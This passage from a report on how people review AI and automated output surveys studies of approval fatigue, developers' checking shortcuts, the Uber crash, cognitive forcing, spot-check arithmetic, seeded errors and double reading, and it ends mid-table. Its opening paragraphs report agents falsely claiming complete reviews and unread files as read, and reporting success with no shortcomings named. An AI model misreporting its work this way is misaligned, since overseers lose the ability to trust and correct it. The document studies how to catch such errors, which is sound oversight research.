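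Agents also claim to have read things they have not. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. About 80% of the reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading because they either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

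An agent's report that names no problems is weak evidence that it succeeded. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. If half of all steps fail, such a report raises the chance of success only from 50% to 58%. Agents typically stopped working once the public tests or their own tests passed. The share of failed steps with such reports ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7, so reviewers can't assume that one agent's reports are as reliable as another's.

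### Approval fatigue

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) describes how repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the same term for what happens to users who must repeatedly click "approve".

People who approve an agent's requests have their own work to do, and each request interrupts it. To judge a request properly, they need to know the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what the action might damage. Approving takes one click and usually does no harm, so people get into the habit of approving without working all this out. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on agents also lose practice in the underlying work, which makes them worse at judging it.

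Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training agents on hasty approvals could create a feedback loop. Agents might learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage more hasty approvals. They did not test this.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. In an illustrative example from OpenAI, an automatic reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) from the company's coding agent.

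To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement. But about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, before they had much time to tire. They may already have had a habit of approving requests, or cared less because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the figure for later in the session comes from different people, who may have clicked through requests faster from the start.

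Anthropic used these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It didn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers or for the check on these commands, so the comparison doesn't show how well either could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

The planted commands were odd errors, yet most testers let them through. People have to read a command to notice that it is strange, just as a radiologist has to recognise the gorilla to notice that it is out of place. Making errors look stranger would therefore do little to help people catch them if they approve requests by habit.

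Many requests never reach a person. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. That figure includes developers who did so for only one type of action, which may have been safe to approve quickly. But an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal the damage.

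Wu and colleagues also cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving each step, these users may be intervening when something looks wrong. If so, they would still have little reason to interrupt an agent whose mistake looks like normal progress.

### Developers' shortcuts

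Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Few watched their agents work in real time. The developers did most of their checking afterwards, relying on four shortcuts.

Some people treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking this way saves a lot of reading, but it misses any step where the agent departed from the plan.

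Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. One said that if people could guarantee the tests captured every requirement, nobody would need to look at the code. That condition is hard to meet, as the refund defect showed. An agent that writes its own tests may also omit the same case from both the code and the tests.

Another shortcut was to skim the agent's summary, its stated reasons and the names of the functions it had written. Skimming can reveal a function that doesn't belong but is unlikely to reveal a familiar function that does the wrong thing.

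When developers lacked the knowledge to judge the work, they tended to trust the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the work is correct if both agents tend to make the same mistakes, as it is when a doctor and an AI system share blind spots.

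Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, and each fix may change something else that the developer then has to review again. Some developers reviewed more strictly when more depended on the result. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

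The interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Developers who delegate longer tasks may need to watch their agents more closely, or may find that even harder.

In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. That would reduce interruptions, but the person would still need more than another summary to look at.

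### A scientist and a team of agents

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) traced who caught which mistakes when AI agents ran experiments on a real instrument. One scientist directed the agents in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours to map how nanoparticles were arranged in two samples. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. Afterwards, an AI system searched the complete transcripts for corrections and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

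Of the specialist agents' errors that somebody caught, the scientist caught 12% in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. The scientist's share of all the errors would be lower if some went unnoticed. But an agent may have corrected some mistakes before the scientist could see them, so a low share doesn't mean that the scientist overlooked the rest.

One of the scientist's catches shows how checking the data can expose an error behind a report that matches expectations. The lead agent had confirmed, as anyone would have expected, that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm. But the scientist noticed in a live plot of where the instrument had actually measured that the points still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then corrected the code, which had not been applying the setting.

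The scientist also spotted that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure, and that some results came from data without a valid signal. The agents more often diagnosed problems from code and logs. They also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value wrong by a factor of ten. The study covered only one scientist and one laboratory, so it can't show how well this division of work would suit other teams.

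### Monitoring a moving machine

A programmer can stop and reread code, but a person monitoring a moving car has to notice a problem, understand it and act within a few seconds. At 45 miles an hour, the car covers 66 feet every second. A person monitoring remotely also depends on what the machine sends. If the display outlines the objects that the software has detected, as in Müller's railway experiment, a person the software missed will have no outline.

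In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automated driving system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

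| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | |
| 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle and again predicts that she will keep to the next lane | |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second without an alert | |
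| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

The software usually gave each object a typical goal, so it assumed, for example, that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Whenever it changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not use her movement to correct the assumption. This resembles a prior-driven error, although the assumption came from the system's design, not from what was common in its training data.

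The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement. The operator had no warning that the software had misjudged the pedestrian's path until the alert, when the car was about 12 feet from her. The lack of a warning was therefore weak evidence that the road was clear.

But the operator was not watching the road closely. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact and stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The crash is therefore an example of complacency, and doesn't show that an attentive monitor would have missed the software's error.

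The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber test car's crash, and listed Uber's weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after 72 routine runs of the test route and did not deserve the main blame. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, which left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

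A human monitor can also cause a machine to reverse a correct decision. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) doesn't explain the wrong answer. The prompt named exactly what to look for, so even a specific prompt doesn't guarantee that a monitor will see it.

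These investigations can't show how often monitors make such mistakes. Researchers could test this directly by inserting known errors into otherwise normal simulated journeys, varying how well the errors match the monitor's expectations, and recording whether the monitor intervenes in time.

### What a spot check can find

An organisation that lets agents work without approving every step can still check a random sample of their outputs. If a share p of the outputs is wrong and the reviewer's catch rate is q, each check has a probability of pq of finding an error. The chance that all n checks find nothing is (1 − pq)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

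1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to a set of outputs, 1% of which are wrong. Anthropic's testers had the lowest catch rate, but they were approving requests as they worked and might do better in a dedicated spot check.

| Catch rate | Chance that 100 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 332 |
| 30% | 26% | 998 |
| 13.6% | 13% | 2,202 |

The catch rate also affects what a clean result means. If 100 checks find nothing, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3.3% of outputs are wrong. For a reviewer who catches 30%, that limit rises to about 9.8%. If they assume that they catch everything, both will conclude that the error rate is below 3%.

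The formula assumes that the sample is random and that each check is independent. It can also mislead if a reviewer catches some kinds of error much more often than others. Suppose half of the errors are odd, with a catch rate of 90%, and half match expectations, with a catch rate of 30%. One hundred checks have a 36% chance of finding an odd error but only a 14% chance of finding one that matches expectations. If the reviewer never thinks to look for a kind of error, such as a file name that reveals the purpose of a test, q is zero for that kind and a larger sample will not help.

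## Changing how one person reviews

Spot checks find few errors if the reviewer's catch rate is low, and changing how the reviewer works may be the easiest way to raise it. Reviewers could write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, read a warning, follow a checklist or run a well-chosen test. For errors that match expectations, a technique is worth adopting if it catches enough additional errors to justify the extra time and false alarms. Few experiments have recorded what reviewers expected, so most of the evidence on these techniques concerns AI errors in general.

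### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes reviewers think before they accept AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause for "diagnostic time-outs", or have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. People who review AI output often have to record their own answer first.

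In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The three requirements worked about equally well.

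| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. If so, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but few hospitals would use a system that was wrong that often.

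People who answer before seeing the AI's assessment may also abandon a good answer later. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and rated a defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But after the first group saw the assessment and could revise their answers, only 43% were right. In the other group, 34% were right after confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the difference between the two groups' final results could easily be due to chance.

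Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict. Of the 74 who had answered first, 10 ended up agreeing with it and 32 chose "medium". The wrong advice mostly left them unsure. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting benefit from answering first.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer helps them when the AI gets worse. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's classification first. The other half classified each sound alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

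The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed graphs from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so a participant's accuracy there is also the share of AI errors they caught. That share averaged 52% with forcing and 65% without. The difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it isn't strong evidence that forcing does harm, but any benefit is probably very small.

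The forced group's unaided answers did not become less accurate during the session, but their final answers did. So the group could still judge the sounds about as well as before, but gave up some correct answers after seeing the AI's.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. The physicians' confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were no worse.

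It was reasonable for the physicians to doubt themselves, given what they had been told. Suppose a physician classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI classifies 96% correctly and that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree about whether a sound is normal, exactly one of them is right. The physician would expect that to be the AI on 24% of all sounds and the physician on only 3%, so the AI should be right in eight out of nine disagreements. Forcing shows the physician the disagreement but gives them no reason to prefer their own answer.

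The number of disagreements could have given participants a reason to doubt the AI. This physician would expect to disagree with the AI on 27% of sounds, but would disagree on 75% if the AI were always wrong. Yet only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

### What forcing can do for expected errors

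Forcing reviewers to judge the evidence before they see the AI's answer can expose an error only if the two answers differ. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, readers caught 39% of the cancers the AI missed, compared with about 71% when they worked unaided. Forcing could have closed that gap if it made readers keep every correct first answer. For the other 29% of those cancers, the reader's first answer would have matched the AI's, and seeing the AI agree might have made the reader more confident in the mistake.

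In some trials, forcing did not help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites one from 2014 in which it did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Reviewers should also keep their first answer hidden from the AI. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 physicians worked on written cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who answered before using the AI then pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that their answers influenced its analysis anyway. If the AI repeats a physician's mistake as a result, its error matches what the physician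 expects, and it might not have made that error alone.

Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, and their overall scores did not reliably differ (82% and 85%, respectively). The trial measured general diagnostic reasoning and included no planted errors, so it is better evidence of how much time answering first adds than of whether it helps physicians catch AI errors.

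People who answer first can still benefit from good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images before seeing the AI's recommendations. After seeing them, they corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Every clinician answered first, so the study can't show whether answering first works better than seeing the AI's recommendation first.

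### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes a few seconds to read, so even a small benefit could justify it. In the first of three experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, telling people about a 20% error rate helped them resist the AI's mistakes. The warning had no obvious downside, because people who read it did no worse when the AI was right.

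A general warning gave mixed results. In the second and third experiments, participants judged whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. The AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. Some participants read a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

| Errors on the samples where the AI was wrong | Warned | Not warned | Warned, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
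| Experiment 2, with AI on | about 17% | about 30% | |
| Experiment 3, with AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Experiment 3, after AI was switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made no reliable difference while the AI was on, but after the researchers switched the AI off, people who had read the warning repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes. Preventing people from learning to repeat an AI's mistakes is useful, but it doesn't help them catch the error they are reviewing.

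Most participants in the third experiment already knew that the AI made mistakes. Among those who used it, 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said they had detected errors. They estimated that about 20% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. But a reviewer who knows how often an AI system is wrong still doesn't know which answers are wrong. A warned reviewer may take an odd-looking error more seriously, but has no reason to suspect one that matches expectations.

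Other evidence suggests that warnings and similar aids mainly make people rely on AI less. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw an AI's advice, and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in wording that implied the answer without stating it. These aids reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people distinguish good advice from bad. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from this experiment that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

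*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. Highlighting inconsistencies could therefore help reviewers catch some errors, but not wrong answers that are consistent throughout.

### Checking figures in company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used one experiment to test several ways of changing how people review AI output. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, basing the errors on mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

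Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI affected later checking. The results came from the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they flagged an error, and half could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

Early errors made no meaningful difference. This is evidence against the idea that a few visible failures will keep people alert, though three examples may be too few to change what they already believe about AI.

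People flagged fewer figures when they also had to enter the correct value. They let more errors through but raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy was similar in the two groups (66% to 68%). In signal detection terms, the extra work made them stricter about what they flagged. An organisation that wants to catch more errors should therefore let reviewers flag a suspected error with one click, have someone else find the correct value, and expect more false alarms.

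The bonus didn't reliably improve accuracy either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that making verification more worthwhile can reduce over-reliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that pay had this effect in their maze experiment. The results may differ because this bonus was small and went to only one person in ten. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and the task was hard, and a bonus can't help someone find an error if they don't understand the rule it breaks.

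Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also raised more false alarms.

This doesn't mean a hospital should recruit sceptics. More than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so sceptics could be more accurate just by flagging more figures, even if they were no better at telling right from wrong. Suppose they catch 8 percentage points more of the errors and wrongly flag 4 points more of the correct figures. Their accuracy would be about 3 points higher in this experiment, but nearly 4 points lower if only 2% of figures were wrong. They might still be better reviewers if missed errors do serious harm. The experiment also didn't assign attitudes at random, so making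 people more sceptical might not have the same effect.

The type of error mattered much more than the changes to the task.

| Type of error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the rules for a valid answer | 31% |

One of the rules shown at the bottom of every screen was that a figure had to cover the whole company. A figure that breaks this rule can come from the right part of the table and look normal, so these errors may be the closest in the experiment to errors that match what reviewers expect.

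But difficulty may explain the low catch rate better than expectation does. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but participants needed to understand the rules to see why, and only 21% accepted it. If people simply passed figures that looked normal, most should have accepted this one too. The result suggests they didn't understand the rules well enough to tell whether a figure was right or wrong.

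Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, so the errors did not slow them down. People who spent longer on the whole task caught somewhat more errors but also raised more false alarms. Extra time alone seems an inefficient way to find errors that a reviewer needs specific knowledge to recognize.

### Checklists and named alternatives

A checklist can supply some of that knowledge if its items are specific, such as "Is there air at the edge of either lung?" A list of findings seems to have helped the radiologists in Williams and colleagues' study notice the breast tumour, though they weren't reviewing AI output.

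Checking each item takes time on every report, including the many that are correct. In the study of live use described earlier, AI drafts saved radiologists about 29 seconds per X-ray. Six checks of five seconds each would use up all of that time. A hospital should therefore choose items for errors that its system makes and that readers tend to miss, such as an omitted pneumothorax.

Specific checklist items can also cause false alarms, as happened when Park and colleagues asked AI models to look for missing steps in reasoning. Similarly, a radiologist who has just read "pneumothorax" on a list may mistake a skin fold for one. And a checklist can't include an error nobody has thought of.

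Asking reviewers to consider alternatives is more flexible, but the alternatives have to include the right answer or lead reviewers to it. If the AI lists them, it may omit the right answer for the same reason that it got the question wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. This helped when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. People adopted the model's suggestions 77% of the time when the suggestions were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong. In a separate condition, people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers and did not show this sign of over-reliance.

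A reviewer of a chest X-ray report could similarly answer "What do you see at the edge of each lung?" before reading the AI's conclusion. This combines cognitive forcing with a specific checklist item. If asked only for a diagnosis, a radiologist could give one after a quick look at the whole film without examining the edges.

Prompts may also help even when they don't name an alternative. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people were better able to recognise flawed claims when asked questions designed to make them reason about an AI's answer. But a person still needs some relevant knowledge or evidence to reason with.

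### More checking and diagnostic checking

A check is diagnostic if its result would probably be different if the output were wrong. Repeating a check that isn't diagnostic adds work without adding evidence. The rule for updating the odds after an output passes a check is

odds that it is wrong after passing = odds before × P(pass if wrong) / P(pass if right)

Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 4% chance that a billing function mishandles refunds. They enter a $50 charge with no refund, and the function returns $50. It would have returned $50 with probability 1 whether or not it handled refunds correctly, so the chance of a mistake is still 4%. Running the test a hundred times or asking three colleagues to repeat it would not lower that chance.

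The next table shows how four versions of the function would respond to this test and two others.

| Version of the function | $50 charge, no refund | $50 charge, $50 refund | $50 charge, $20 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts refunds correctly | $50 | $0 | $30 |
| Ignores refunds | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Adds refunds to the bill | $50 | $100 | $70 |
| Cancels the whole bill after any refund | $50 | $0 | $0 |

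Testing a refund equal to the charge exposes two of the three mistakes, and the right answer is obvious, so the result is hard to misread. But a function that cancels the whole bill would pass this test, so the programmer should also try the $20 refund. If a test catches 90% of the ways the function might mishandle refunds, and a correct function always passes, passing it lowers the chance of a mistake from 4% to about 0.4%.

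To find an error that matches expectations, a reviewer should choose a case where the usual answer and the right answer differ. For the program that merges class times, the reviewer can enter two classes, one of which begins exactly when the other ends. For a chest report that says "normal", the reviewer can look closely at the places where a likely but easily missed abnormality would appear, as well as confirming each sentence of the report.

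Most of the effort goes into thinking of the test. A reviewer has to know enough about the work to guess how it might be wrong, which may be one reason advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Many participants failed after running only generic checks, which suggests that diagnostic checks would have helped. But participants chose their own checks, and those who thought of the right ones may have been better programmers in other ways. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some reviewers to write one test for a specific possible mistake and others to spend the same time on checks of their choice.

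Diagnostic checks can raise false alarms if the reviewer misunderstands the requirement. A company might want the function to total only charges and list refunds separately, in which case $50 would be the right answer to all three tests. The reviewer should confirm what the function is supposed to do and write down the expected result before running the test.

Writing down the expected result is also a form of cognitive forcing, but here the reviewer gives an answer they can defend. A physician who hears a faint murmur may reasonably defer to an AI system that is supposedly 96% accurate. A programmer who has written "$0" and sees "$50" has much less reason to defer.

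## Changing the system around the reviewer

A diagnostic test helps only if the reviewer thinks to use it. An organisation can depend less on any one reviewer by auditing work the reviewer has approved, planting errors to see how many the reviewer catches, or giving the same output to a second reader. Each of these methods can still miss errors that match expectations if the organisation sets it up badly.

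### Random audits

An audit usually covers only a small share of the outputs, and auditors may be tempted to pick the suspicious ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an extreme case. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. If people read only flagged transcripts, they never see errors that look normal to the monitors, and the company can't learn how common such errors are.

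Auditing only odd or low-confidence outputs has the same effect. The less reliable system described earlier produced 50 odd outputs, 10 of them wrong, and 950 typical ones, 38 of them wrong. An audit of the odd outputs finds up to 10 errors and gives no information about the other 38. If the auditor also checks 100 typical outputs chosen at random and finds 4 errors, the estimate for all 950 is 38 errors, because each output checked represents 9.5 typical ones. The estimate is rough, since 4 errors in 100 is consistent with any true error rate from about 1% to 10%.

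Software should pick the outputs to audit at random after the reviewer has approved them, so that the reviewer can't take extra care over those outputs. The audit also has to be more thorough than the original review. By the spot-check formula, a sample reveals little if the auditor's catch rate is low, and an auditor who skims a "normal chest" report will probably pass it for the same reason the reviewer did. A hospital could instead ask two radiologists to read the film without seeing the report. Comparing reports with patients' later CT scans would be cheaper, but doctors mostly order those scans for patients they already suspect of having something wrong, so the audit would again leave out people who seemed healthy.

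### Seeded errors at airports

When errors are rare, even a good random audit finds few. An organisation can learn faster from seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real outputs. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection. Software inserts stored images of knives, guns and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the projected image removed.

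In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 projections that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained a projection. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item.

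The projections therefore helped distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstated how much the screeners caught. Screeners scored higher on projections than on covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% to catch 90% of real threats. In an earlier study that they cite, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved, perhaps because they came to recognise the images. The 79% is not the catch rate for real smugglers either, because the airport chose the items and set each test's difficulty. The odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest.

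Airports also hope that projections will counter the prevalence effect by making threats less rare. The study can't show whether they do, because every screener saw projections. Projections may also have a side effect, because a screener who flags a bag and learns that it contains no projection may assume the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing covert tests partly for this reason.

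Scoring an individual takes many seeds. Researchers measure a score's reliability as the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the first six months of the data, 93 projections gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, which is safer when a low score has consequences for someone, took 357 projections. If 2.9% of bags contain a projection, a screener has to examine about 3,200 bags to see 93. Measuring a whole department is easier. If radiologists catch 60% of 300 seeds between them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

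### Seeds that resemble the errors reviewers miss

Easy seeds are particularly dangerous when the aim is to measure how many expectation-matching errors get through. The earlier reviewer caught 48 of 80 errors, 36 of them odd and 12 expectation-matching. If 80% of the hospital's seeds were odd, the reviewer would catch 78% of the seeds. The hospital would then divide 48 by 0.78, conclude that there had been about 62 errors, and believe that 14 remained when there were actually 32.

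*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of seeds that represent the items screeners have to find. For AI output, the best source is probably errors that reviewers approved and a random audit later found. A hospital could also delete a confirmed pneumothorax from a correct report and leave the usual sentence about normal lungs. It should report the catch rate for each kind of seed separately, since the average depends on the mix of seeds.

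The kind of airport software Buser and colleagues studied recorded hits and misses but no usable false-alarm rate, so its scores could not separate sensitivity from criterion. Some airport systems insert whole images of prepared bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure both hit and false-alarm rates. A hospital could do the same with complete past cases. This would also be safer than altering a live patient's report, because the software would then have to restore the correct text even if the reviewer missed the planted error.

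### Independent double reading

In double reading, two people examine the same case without seeing each other's conclusions. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two cancers found this way. One appeared as a subtle distortion on only one of the two standard views of a 41-year-old woman's breast. The other appeared as a faint patch near the edge of a 52-year-old woman's mammogram. In each case, only one reader reported the abnormality. Because these are teaching cases, they show how double reading can help but don't establish how often it does.

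How much a second reader adds depends on whether the two miss the same things. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each reader misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of AI models, but it holds for any two reviewers. If each reviewer misses 70% of expectation-matching errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 49%, so the pair catches 51%. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, both miss about 57% and the pair catches about 43%. If they always miss the same errors, the pair catches 30%, the same as one reviewer alone.

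Double reading works poorly when both radiologists edit the same AI draft, because the draft can mislead both in the same way. It would be better for one of them to read the film without the draft. Two readers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently flags 10% of correct reports by mistake, together they wrongly flag 19%, and somebody has to settle the disagreements.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

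Two independent reviews also provide an estimate of how many errors remain. Say that one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the 15 errors they found are half of the total, there are 30. In general,

estimated total = (errors the first finds × errors the second finds) / errors both find

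The estimated total number of errors here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so an estimated 5 remain. With such small numbers, chance can change the estimate considerably. If only 8 errors had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 37.5, with about 10 remaining.

The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other reviewer finds it. That assumption fails if some errors are harder for everyone to find. The next table uses the earlier 80 errors and two reviewers who work independently, each catching 90% of the odd errors and 30% of the expectation-matching ones. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

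| | Odd errors | Expectation-matching errors | All errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 40 | 80 |
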